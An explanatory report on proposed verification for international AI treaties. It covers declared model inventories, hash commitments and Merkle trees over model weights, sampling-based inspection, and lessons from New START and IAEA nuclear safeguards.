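# Declared Model Inventories and Committed Weights in Proposed AI Treaty Verification

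## What a declared-model scheme is and who has proposed one

A declared-model scheme is a proposed way to check that a state complies with a treaty on artificial intelligence. The state lists the AI models it may run, in a form that identifies each model without handing it over, and inspectors later check that what runs on the state's computers is on the list. No treaty of this kind is in force. The idea comes from a small research literature, most of it published since 2023, on how rival governments could verify limits on AI.

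A government that restrains its own AI industry wants proof that its rival is doing the same, since one-sided restraint could leave it behind. A list of committed models is an attempt to supply that proof without handing over the model files. The obvious alternative, opening the models to a rival's inspectors, would give away some of a country's most valuable files.

### The vocabulary

An AI model of the sort such a treaty would cover is a very large file of numbers called weights, up to trillions of them. Anyone who copies the file has the model. Training is the long computation that produces the weights by adjusting them until the model's outputs fit its training data. Inference is running the finished model, as when a user sends a question and chips use the weights to compute an answer. The same specialised chips can do both kinds of work, so finding a data centre reveals little about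 what happens inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the field's difficulties.

A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single number in the file gives a different one. In practice, nobody can work backwards from a good hash to the file or find a second file with the same hash. A commitment, which builds on hashing, is a short value that a state hands over now to tie itself to particular weights, and that it can later open for checking.

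The Prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the Verifier is the party that checks it. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, take both terms from computer security. The Prover can be a company or a government, and the Verifier can be a rival government or an international body. In a treaty between two powers, each would be both Prover and Verifier.

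### One round of checking

Suppose a state declares five models, A to E. It deposits a commitment for each one with an international body, and the weights stay where they are. The five commitments are the declared set. From then on, at random moments, the state's chips, or devices attached to them, log a hash of whatever piece of a model the chips hold in memory.

Months later, an inspector picks one chip and one moment and asks what the logged hash was computed from. The state answers that it was a piece of model C. Inside a secured room, equipment that the inspector trusts takes the weights of model C, confirms that they match the commitment, works out which piece that chip should have held, and hashes it. If the result equals the logged hash, the chip held a piece of model C at that moment. If no declared model yields the logged hash, the chip may have been running a sixth model, a further-trained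 version of model C, or something else entirely, such as a weather forecast. The logging may also have gone wrong.

A single match covers one chip at one moment, so the scheme depends on sampling. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the arithmetic for a related design, which hashes the traffic in and out of a data centre. If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random draws catch at least one false record with probability

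1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 draws give a 96% chance of catching the Prover, while a hundred draws give less than 10%. These chances do not depend on the total number of records, so the number of draws need not rise as data centres grow. But draws can only test records that exist, so they cannot detect chips in an unreported building, which log nothing.

### The four questions

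That last problem is one of four that any such scheme has to solve. Baker and colleagues set them out as "subgoals", and their labels have passed into later work:

- 1A: Are the declarations true? The Prover may claim to have trained or run a model in one way and have done something else.
- 1B: Do the declared models have the properties that the treaty requires? A declaration can be honest and still report a breach, such as a model whose training data include prohibited biological sequences.
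- 2A: Do the declarations account for all the large-scale work that the known chips did?
- 2B: Are there large collections of chips that nobody declared?

If all four answers are satisfactory, the Prover cannot have put a large amount of AI computing to a forbidden use. "Large" here means roughly what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. The framework counts computing because the alternatives are harder to count without intruding. Electricity has too many other uses, and stored data or algorithms take up too little space.

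This choice limits what a list of models can establish. If a country declares that it runs only five models, compute accounting can support only the weaker claim that no large amount of computing went to anything else. A small model can stay below the threshold, and so can a few copies of a large one. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even without mass deployment. They think that on-chip features and network taps (devices that record data passing between machines) might detect smaller uses, and that power sensors and staff interviews probably would not.

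A Prover that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Suppose, to use invented figures, that three of the four checks would each catch a violation 95% of the time, and the search for hidden chips would catch one 20% of the time. A Prover that chose to hide chips would then have only about a 20% chance of being caught. Several small violations, one under each check, could also add up to a large one. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check lower than the treaty's own, for instance at half.

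In this framework, matching hashes in the imagined round helps with 1A and 2A because it identifies the weights on the sampled chips. To check how model C came to have those weights, the Verifier would have to run part of the training again. Finding out whether model C could help someone build a weapon requires testing the model itself. Neither the matching nor the test bears on 2B.

### Who has proposed what

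Several researchers and groups developed the scheme. Yonadav Shavit contributed an early part in 2023. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) credits him with the idea of activity logs on chips that inspectors could read, and Baker and colleagues cite him for the idea of re-running random segments of training. Much of the later work has come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart, surveyed the options. A full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, followed in November 2025. *Article VII* of a related treaty text, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,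 covers the use of chips. The newest design is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya from June 2026.

These authors do not all want the same thing declared.

| Proposal | What the Prover declares | What the Verifier checks it against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shavit (2023), as later authors describe it | Training runs | Activity logs on chips; random segments of training, run again |
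| Wasil and colleagues | Chips, data centres and their purposes | Chip identifiers read on site; activity logs; satellite images and other intelligence |
| Scher and Thiergart | Workloads, in a registry of what each chip did | Partial re-runs; memory snapshots; a count of the chip-hours left over |
| Baker and colleagues | Ownership of large clusters, and their use, including weights, data and code | On-chip features, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence |
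| *Article VII* | Workloads and operations of chips | Re-runs at an international facility; inspectors; cameras; power, heat and network readings |
| Cankaya | Models, and the workloads that used them | Hashes of network traffic, with a random sample re-run |

The early proposals focus on the size of training runs. A treaty that forbids runs above a certain amount of computing requires evidence that nobody exceeded the limit, but it doesn't require a list of models. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre would make the case that it complied. It keeps a registry of its chips' activities, and the Verifier confirms enough of the entries that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. They acknowledge that the size of a training run is a proxy. A better treaty might restrict dangerous development directly, but they think the science of AI safety is too immature to specify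 how. MIRI's treaty work still emphasises training. In a talk that the research group FAR.AI summarises in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher proposes an international body that would enforce bans on large training runs and restrict research.

But a check that looks only for training runs will miss a forbidden model that already exists, because the model can run for years without more training. Wasil and colleagues, whose ten methods target unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, leave the detection of unauthorised deployment to future work. To establish anything about which models are running, a scheme needs declarations of either models or workloads. A workload is a single job, such as a particular model answering one request on certain chips at a certain hour. Declaring workloads is more demanding because each declaration covers the model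 and much else.

Cankaya argues for the heavier duty. He thinks totals, such as the computing spent on training or the split between training and inference, are little help in detecting whether a state is covertly breaking the kinds of rules he has in mind. The hardest violation to catch is running a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, because the weights are exactly what they should be. He reasons that a check fine enough to catch this would also catch an unlisted model or a secret training run, provided that re-running the declared work has to account for the recorded traffic. This reasoning seems sound for chips under observation, but the Prover must keep, or be able to regenerate, everything that the taps have hashed. Cankaya asks his readers how feasible it is to require that the incoming traffic account for everything that leaves the machines.

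His paper is also the closest anyone has come to a declared-model scheme of the kind in the imagined round. One of his example treaty rules would require developers to commit every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) to at least one independent body without revealing it. Another would require approval of each system before deployment, even for use inside the company that made it, perhaps based on a standard set of tests. To check compliance, network taps hash the traffic of the Prover's machines and send only the hashes to the Verifier, which later picks some at random. The Prover feeds the data behind those hashes into an isolated facility on its own site. There, computers belonging to each side repeat the work separately, check among other things that the model is on the approved list, and release a verdict only if they agree.

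Unlike the imagined round, Cankaya's scheme uses network traffic as its default evidence, with snapshots of chip memory as an optional second source. His Verifier mostly infers which model ran by checking whether the declared model reproduces the recorded outputs, rather than by looking at the weights on the chip.

None of these authors has specified the whole scheme. Cankaya calls his paper a working draft and its account of possible attackers under-developed, and he leaves out both the secure installation of the equipment and the investigation of mismatches. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of his design, stresses at his request that many pieces still need extensive work. The traffic-hashing paper by Cankaya and colleagues addresses 1A and 2A but excludes the properties of models and the search for hidden chips. Baker and colleagues cover all four questions, but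 they offer more than twenty mechanisms to choose from rather than a single protocol. Many of the technologies involved do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attempt to defeat them, and Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around the on-chip and off-chip ones until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise judge that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of research first. They are still somewhat hopeful about the near term because they think physical access for inspectors can often replace technology that is not ready, which would make much of the remaining difficulty political rather than technical.

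### The political position

Verification is not on the public agenda of the AI dialogue between the United States and China. The two governments set up the dialogue in September 2026 to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, which Washington now calls super intelligence, and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government's announcement mentions verification, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel was still not working days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign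 SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which also reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The closest item to verification is the expected exchange of testing practices, which might one day help with question 1B, but sharing a testing method commits neither state to letting the other test its models.

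## Declarations and unique identifiers in arms control

Arms-control treaties have relied for decades on declarations, in which a state formally lists the items it holds that the treaty covers, usually with their number, type and location. The other side must then confirm that the entries match real objects and look for objects that have no entry. Negotiators have become quite good at the first task. The second is harder and can't be done from the list alone.

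The most detailed recent example is New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011 to February 2026.

### How New START checked a declaration

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) capped each side at 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each side gave the other a database of these weapons, updated it every six months, and notified the other of changes in between. The two governments had exchanged over 2,300 notifications by the time of the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). They shared geographic coordinates and serial numbers with each other but did not make them public.

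A land-based missile became accountable under the treaty on the day it first left its factory. After that, it was allowed only in certain kinds of places, such as bases, storage sites and repair plants. A spare missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit between two of them. A missile anywhere else was a violation, regardless of its paperwork.

Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, like a serial number, that tied it to its entry. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, each side marked its own weapons with its own technology, could never change the mark, and gave the other side the data. For a missile in a sealed launch canister, the owner put the identifier on the missile's first stage and repeated it on the canister. For a deployed missile, the owner also repeated it on or near the launcher, so inspectors could read the number without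 opening anything. The earlier START treaty gave inspectors a narrower right, which the State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* sets out for land-based missiles on mobile launchers.

An inspection began when a team landed at an agreed airport. The team had at most four hours to name the site it wanted to see. The host then had to stop moving treaty items at that site and take the team there. If the team went straight on to a second site, the host had 24 hours to get the team there. On site, the inspectors counted what they found, read identifiers from a spot their escort chose, and compared the results with the database. At an operational missile base, they could also pick a missile and count its warheads.

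Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year, ten at operational bases ("Type One") and eight at places such as storage sites and former bases ("Type Two"). Both used all 18 in 2011. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had made 14 and Russia 12, according to the State Department's table *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

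These are small samples. Suppose that one side had secretly put an extra warhead on 5% of its missiles, and that each of the ten Type One inspections a year checked one missile at random. By the sampling formula in the previous section, a year of inspections would have had a 40% chance of finding at least one of the altered missiles. Over ten years the chance would have risen to more than 99%, so the scheme was much better at catching a lasting violation than a brief one.

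Inspectors can also only confirm a number under the rule that defines it. START's counting rule overstated how many warheads were deployed, even if every entry was correct under the rule. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the rule put the American total at over 5,900 in July 2009, when the Pentagon said the real figure was under 2,200. New START counted the warheads on each missile, though it still counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. A treaty on AI would face the same choice between counting something easy to check, such as the chips that could run a model, and measuring what matters, which is how much the model is used.

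New START inspectors could visit only declared bases, other listed facilities and places that had once been on the list. To find a missile hidden in an unlisted building, each side had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence. The treaty banned interference with these methods and prohibited most kinds of concealment, although it allowed weather shelters and cover at missile bases.

### How the checking ended

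Inspections stopped well before the treaty ended. They paused during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia closed its sites to them. According to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026), Russia said that Western sanctions over the war in Ukraine had made flights, transit visas and payments too difficult for its inspectors to work in the United States. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, and then stopped sending notifications and data. The State Department (2025) called the suspension legally invalid and said it could not certify that Russia was complying.

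The United States retaliated in kind, and in June 2023 the State Department (2023) announced that it would no longer facilitate Russian inspections on American territory. It also explained that most notifications are meant to help each side verify the other's compliance, especially in combination with inspections. Inspectors need an up-to-date database to compare missiles with, and their inspections help confirm that the database is accurate.

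New START expired on 5 February 2026. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia both said they had kept to the numerical limits after the checks stopped. Russia had offered to extend the treaty for a year but never got a formal answer, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted any new agreement to include China, which refused to take part. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that six months after the expiry, Washington and Moscow were not holding talks on a replacement.

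The system depended on each government's continued willingness to admit inspectors. It broke down when that willingness ended, not because the identifiers failed, and the technical quality of the checks made no difference. The United States still had its own intelligence, which can judge whether Russia is breaking its promises, according to Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator for the treaty, in an ABC News report carried by WHEE. A government that lost access to a rival's AI data centres would be worse off, because the buildings alone reveal so little.

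### Correctness and completeness

In nuclear safeguards, a declaration is correct if its contents are true, and complete if it contains everything it should. In Baker and colleagues' framework, correctness corresponds to question 1A, and completeness covers questions 2A (undeclared work on known chips) and 2B (hidden chips).

In Iraq, inspectors checked the correctness of a declaration that left out a secret weapons programme. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that such material does not go into weapons. They regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and accounted for the declared material there. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work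 had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's chemical analysis of samples pointed to several occasions, which suggested that the declaration left out some plutonium. The agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected the waste was stored. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors had caught an incomplete declaration, but they could not find out what was missing without access that North Korea could deny.

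The Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997, was the main response. A state that accepts it declares not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, manufacture of enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already visiting. They can also take swabs to look for the tiny particles that enrichment and plutonium work leave behind, which are very hard to clean away. A state with a covert programme now has to keep its mines, suppliers, staff and any leftover particles consistent with a false account.

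Most of this approach would transfer to AI. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, and a state could declare chip purchases, power contracts and buildings as well as models. The swabs would not transfer, because running a forbidden model leaves heat, an electricity bill and perhaps some log files. The heat and the bill look the same whichever model is running, and the operator can delete the logs.

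Even with the Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can only report that it has found no indication of undeclared material or activities, so somebody has to decide how much remaining doubt is tolerable. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws this lesson for AI from the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which the two sides proposed different numbers of inspections. Both numbers were political judgments about acceptable uncertainty, not seismologists' calculations. The talks failed to ban underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checks.

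### The cryptographic escrow

A complete declaration of nuclear sites is also a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a solution to this problem that is the closest precedent for a declared set of AI models. The United States wanted North Korea to declare its whole nuclear programme, but North Korea had reason to fear that the talks would collapse and leave the Americans knowing where its sites were. The proposed escrow would let North Korea commit to the full declaration on the first day and reveal the contents a piece at a time. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had explored the same idea for lists of warheads. The 2019 paper develops it for sites, with each site's entry including its stock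 of warheads and material.

The construction goes as follows.

1. Lay a grid over the map of the country, with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart. For North Korea this gives 420 × 360 = 151,200 points, each about a mile from the next and each with its own 18-digit binary address.
2. Write an entry for every point. It records either a site and its details or the fact that there is nothing there. Hash each entry together with a secret random number, so that nobody can find the contents by guessing.
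3. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, then do the same with the results, until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The state publishes only the root, which would fit on a slip of paper.
4. To reveal one site, hand over its entry and the 18 neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root. The inspector recomputes the root. If it matches, the entry was in the original declaration, and the inspector has learned nothing about the other points.

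The outer layer of each entry holds the facility's type, coordinates and status, plus a hash of an inner layer. The inner layer holds the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. A state could reveal where a site is months before it reveals what is there. The outer layer also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the state made the commitment after it received that number.

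In the paper's example, North Korea would first freeze production and agree not to move weapons between sites, while satellites watched for traffic. Inspectors would then visit the sites one after another, compare each with its entry and tag what they found.

Checking that the declaration is complete depends on the entries for empty points. Suppose American intelligence spots suspicious activity at some location. The United States names the coordinates, and North Korea has to open enough of the tree to show whether it declared a site there. If it did, the inspectors wait until that site is due for inspection. If the entry is empty, a special inspection follows. North Korea cannot add the site afterwards, because changing any entry would change the root. The risk of a challenge gives North Korea a reason to declare every site at the start.

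The scheme has weaknesses that an AI version would share. Philippe and his co-authors accept that the state may want to choose the order in which it opens sites, perhaps starting with those its rival already knows. In that case, fifty successful inspections would be very weak evidence about the fifty-first site, since the state could have left any problematic sites until last. Each challenge also reveals something about the challenger's intelligence, and each answer reveals whether there is a site at that point. With unlimited challenges, the United States could go through the grid square by square and obtain the map that the escrow was meant to withhold. The two governments would therefore have to bargain over a quota, much as they did in 1963.

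The cryptography proves only that the declaration has not changed, because a false declaration also produces a valid root. Inspectors must establish that the declaration is correct, and establishing that it is complete requires both outside grounds for suspecting an omission and a right of access.

The talks with North Korea broke down in 2019, and the escrow exists only as a design. Later work focuses on warheads again. Glaser (2021), in *Managing Sensitive Information for Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, shows a declaration as a numbered list of hashes in which only the entries for one site are readable. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) translates treaty limits into a cryptographic framework that lets each side challenge the other's past commitments and verify selected parts of its inventory.

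### Where the analogy with AI models breaks

Because a missile is a single object, inspectors who found the same identifier on two missiles would have had proof that something was wrong. Duplicates are normal with AI models, since a company may run thousands of identical copies of one model, all with the same hash. A declared set can therefore limit which models a state runs, but not how many copies. Capping the use of a permitted model would require counting chips or measuring computation.

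AI models can also be moved much faster than missiles. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a link carrying 100 gigabits per second can move in 80 seconds. This undermines surprise inspections. Under New START, inspectors could tell the host which site they had chosen and still expect the missiles to be there when they arrived. A data centre's operator could replace every model in the building in that time. The evidence for AI therefore has to exist before anyone announces an inspection, so the proposals have the inspector pick a past record rather than a site to visit. The inspection is still a surprise because the operator doesn't know in advance which record the inspector will pick. Sampling also becomes easier, since drawing thousands of records takes less effort than flying ten inspection teams to Siberia.

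National borders also matter less for AI models than for nuclear weapons. New START barred each side from basing its strategic weapons abroad. A state could run a forbidden model on rented chips in a country outside the AI treaty, and its own data centres would still pass every check.

A hash identifies a model more reliably than a serial number identifies a missile. A missile's owner attaches its serial number, and could in principle put the same number on a second missile and keep the two apart. A hash is computed from the weights themselves, so nobody can transfer it to a different model. But someone has to handle the secret weights to compute the hash, whereas a serial number reveals nothing about how a missile works. Hashes are also sensitive to trivial changes. Repainting a missile does not change its identity, but altering a single weight changes a model's hash, so a hash check cannot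 distinguish a harmless altered copy from a forbidden model.

AI models also have no equivalent to leaving the factory, the point at which a missile became accountable and which satellites or inspectors could hope to observe. A training run saves many intermediate versions, and a developer can make a new model from an old one in hours by training it a little further. Cankaya's rule that developers commit every checkpoint is meant to create an equivalent point, but it relies on the developer to report each checkpoint.

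The escrow's challenge procedure is also harder to apply to models than to buildings. A state could arrange its tree by hash instead of by map reference, and then prove that any given model is or is not on its list. There are far too many possible hashes to give each one an entry, but Philippe and his co-authors point to other data structures for such cases. However, a challenger would first need the hash of a suspicious model, which has to come from the host's own chips, a spy or a leaker, whereas a satellite can supply the coordinates of a suspicious building without the host's help.

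Chips are a closer counterpart to missiles than models are. A chip comes from a factory, can't be copied like a file, and sits in a building with a fixed location and a power line. A treaty could follow New START and the Additional Protocol quite closely by listing chips in a database with identifiers, requiring notification when they move, and allowing challenge inspections of suspicious buildings. This system would be harder to run than those, because there are millions of chips and one fits in a coat pocket. Inspectors could check the list of models only on the chips in the database.

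Commitments would also leave a Verifier with less information it could read if a government stopped sharing data, as Russia did in 2023. The United States still had twelve years of readable declarations about Russian forces. Under an AI treaty that used commitments, the Verifier would have only hashes, which would still bind the Prover to its past declarations but which only the Prover could open.

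## Cryptographic commitments to a model's weights

The commitments in a declared set must prevent the Prover from swapping the declared model for another. They must also reveal nothing about the weights to the Verifier.

### Binding and hiding

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the standard definitions. A commitment scheme is an algorithm

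com = Commit(m; r),

which takes a message m (here, the weights) and a random value r that the Prover keeps secret, and returns a short value com. To open the commitment, the Prover shows m and r, and the Verifier runs the algorithm again and compares the results. A simple version hashes the two together, so that com = H(m ‖ r), where ‖ means writing one string after the other.

The scheme is binding if nobody with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of finding two different messages m and m′, with random values r and r′, for which Commit(m; r) = Commit(m′; r′).

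Hiding is defined by a game. An opponent picks any two messages. The Prover flips a fair coin to choose one, commits to it with a fresh r, and gives the opponent the commitment. The scheme is hiding if the opponent's chance of guessing which message was chosen is at most negligibly better than one half. The test is demanding because the opponent knows both messages.

A bare hash does not hide which of two known messages was committed, since an opponent can hash both and see which one matches. Suppose a state declares a model by its plain hash, and a rival's spies have already stolen a copy. The rival can hash its copy, find the same value on the list, and learn that the stolen file is genuine and that the state has declared it. If the Prover includes a 256-bit random value r in the hash, the rival would also have to guess r, which is infeasible. The random value also hides whether two countries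 have declared the same model.

It matters even more for the small files that go with the weights. Nobody can guess a trillion weights, but a description of a model's architecture (how many layers it has, how wide they are) has so few plausible values that a rival could hash them all and see which one matches the commitment.

No scheme can be both perfectly binding and perfectly hiding against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so hash commitments aim to be binding and hiding only against realistic opponents. If a commitment to weights failed to hide them, the damage would be limited, because 32 bytes can't contain a 2-terabyte file. At worst, a rival could confirm guesses about the weights. A failure of binding would be more serious, because a Prover could prepare a harmless model and a forbidden one with the same commitment, then open whichever suited it. In 2017 researchers produced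 two PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function. For a good 256-bit hash, finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts.

Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side propose a hash function it trusts and that the parties combine the two so that the result is secure if either function is. The United States might propose SHA-3, and China might propose its national standard, SM3. If doubts about either function arose later, the Prover could commit again with new functions. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the old and new commitments open to the same file.

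### Signatures, encrypted copies and watermarks

A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces software that signs AI models and records each signature in a public log, so that a rogue employee can't quietly release a model in the company's name. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that worked on the project, describes the format as a list of the model's files and their hashes, with one signature over the whole list. Plain hashes are safe there because the users already have the files. A treaty would need signatures as well as commitments. Under the proposal by Philippe and colleagues, the state signs each commitment so that it can't later deny having made it.

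An encrypted copy contains the whole model, so the Verifier would hold 2 terabytes that become usable if the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher. Encryption doesn't guarantee binding either, because with some ciphers a sender can prepare one file that decrypts to different messages under different keys. Unlike a commitment, though, an encrypted copy lets a Prover who loses the original model restore it.

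A watermark is a mark hidden inside a model. *Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes how several developers who train a model together can embed their identities in it. The mark is meant to prove ownership, so it should survive some later editing. A commitment, by contrast, does not change the weights, and any later edit to them breaks the match.

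### From a trillion weights to 32 bytes

A model on disk is a collection of tensors, which are named tables of numbers. Saving the same tensors in a different order produces a different file and a different hash, so a treaty has to prescribe one layout. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for settling disputes over a neural network's outputs, sorts the tensors by name. It then hashes each one's raw bytes together with its number format, its shape and the spacing of its entries in memory.

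A treaty version could go as follows.

1. Sort the tensors by name and write each one out row by row in a stated number format.
2. Cut the result into pieces of 4 MB, the leaves of a Merkle tree. Number the leaves and give each its own secret random value. One 32-byte key can generate all of these values.
3. Hash each leaf with its number and its random value, then join the hashes into a single root, as in the North Korean escrow.
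4. Hash the root together with commitments to the architecture and any other files needed to run the model. Publish only the final value.

*OVIG* (2026), a design for checking outsourced training, numbers its leaves in the same way, which fixes the position of each piece. Each leaf needs its own random value because a proof about one leaf exposes the hash of its neighbour. Without that value, a rival could compare the exposed hash with hashes of pieces from published models and find out which parts the developer had reused.

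*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies another safeguard for its Merkle trees. It requires a 0 byte in front of each leaf and a 1 byte in front of each joined pair of hashes before they are hashed. Without these prefixes, someone could pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as a leaf.

The fourth step is necessary because the same weights in a different architecture make a different model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) assumes that both sides know the architecture, but a state might well want to keep it secret. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose keeping it secret by hashing a private description of the architecture together with roots for the training data and the initial weights.

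A model with one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 TB, or 500,000 leaves of 4 MB. The Merkle tree needs 19 levels to hold them, since 2^19 is 524,288. A proof that one leaf belongs to the model consists of the leaf, its random value and one neighbouring hash per level, which adds 19 × 32 = 608 bytes. The whole tree holds about a million hashes and takes up about 32 MB. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take up about 810 GB, the tree would have 18 levels and the proof would be 32 bytes shorter.

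Smaller leaves reveal less when the Prover opens one. A 4 MB leaf contains 2 million parameters, while a 4 KB leaf contains 2,000. However, 4 KB leaves require a larger tree, with 500 million leaves, 32 GB of storage and proofs of 928 bytes. This still seems manageable next to a 2 TB model.

### The declared set as a tree of models

The list of models has its own Merkle tree, in which each leaf is one model's commitment. In the hypothetical round of checks with five models, A to E, proving that model C is on the list takes three hashes. Less than 800 bytes of hashes then link any 4 MB piece of model C to the 32-byte root of the whole list.

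To add a model F, the Prover puts it at the end of the list, publishes a new root, and shows that A to E have not changed. Laurie and colleagues solve the same problem for public logs of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. Let X be the joint hash of A to D, and let e and f be the leaf hashes of E and F. Omitting the extra bytes of value 1, the old root is H(X ‖ e) and the new root is H(X ‖ H(e ‖ f)). The Prover sends X, e and f, and the Verifier recomputes both roots. If they match the published roots, the old entries are unchanged. For a list of a thousand models, such a proof contains at most 11 hashes.

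Retiring a model is more awkward, because if the Prover deleted the entry, inspectors could no longer check records from when the model was allowed. The Prover would instead add a notice withdrawing the model from a certain date. It could use the tree to prove that a notice exists, but it would have to reveal the whole list to prove that there is none. To avoid this, the Prover could publish a second small tree with one leaf per model, each marked "active" or "retired". It would also have to keep the retired weights for as long as inspectors might ask about them, and neither tree can show that the Prover has stopped using them.

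The Prover can open an entry in stages, from proving that it is on the list to feeding the whole file to the equipment in a secured room. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) also describes using commitments in zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm a statement about the committed model without opening the commitment.

A dishonest Prover might give its rival one root and the international body another. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log's operator can show different versions of the log to different readers, so users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Treaty parties could check for this by comparing the 32-byte roots they receive. If each signed commitment also includes a hash of the previous one, as Philippe and colleagues propose, a Prover that keeps two histories leaves signed evidence of both.

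### The same weights in another form

Operators often store each weight in 1 byte instead of 2 to save memory. This changes the root completely, even without further training. The Prover could declare each stored version separately, or it could declare the 2-byte version and a rounding rule that the inspectors' equipment would apply before hashing. The rule would have to reproduce the stored file bit for bit. The treaty would have to define whether a rounded model counts as the declared one, because hashing can't determine that.

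Splitting a model differently across chips is a milder problem, because the numbers stay the same. The root is unaffected as long as the layout describes the whole model and ignores the chips. But an inspector checking one chip's part has to know how the operator divided each tensor, and may need many leaves. For example, a tensor of 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns at 2 bytes per number fills about 135 leaves. If eight chips share it by rows, each chip's part covers about 17 leaves, but if they share it by columns, each part includes a strip of every row and so touches all 135.

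### Commitments to meaningless data

The commitment algorithm accepts any input, so a Prover could commit to 2 TB of random numbers. It could also publish 32 random bytes that were not computed from any file. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, which offers a way to check a model's answers against committed weights, assumes that the commitment to the weights is correct. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a developer that supplies every commitment can fabricate a consistent set for "phantom computations". They propose an independent witness, such as a network tap that belongs to the auditor.

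A false entry is of limited use to a cheat because binding prevents the Prover from replacing it with a real model later, and a chip that runs a real model won't produce hashes that match the committed noise. False entries can still pad the list and waste inspectors' time.

When the Prover deposits the commitment, the Verifier could ask to see a few random leaves in a secured room. If the Prover could not open half of all the leaves, 20 random draws would miss the problem about once in a million times. This test catches missing files but not useless ones, because a few megabytes of trained weights look much like random numbers. Somebody has to run the file to find out whether it is a working model.

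### Lost openings

A Prover might say that it has lost the weights. Or it might have lost only the key behind the random values, so the weights survive but nobody can match them to the commitment. An outside observer cannot tell an honest loss from a refusal.

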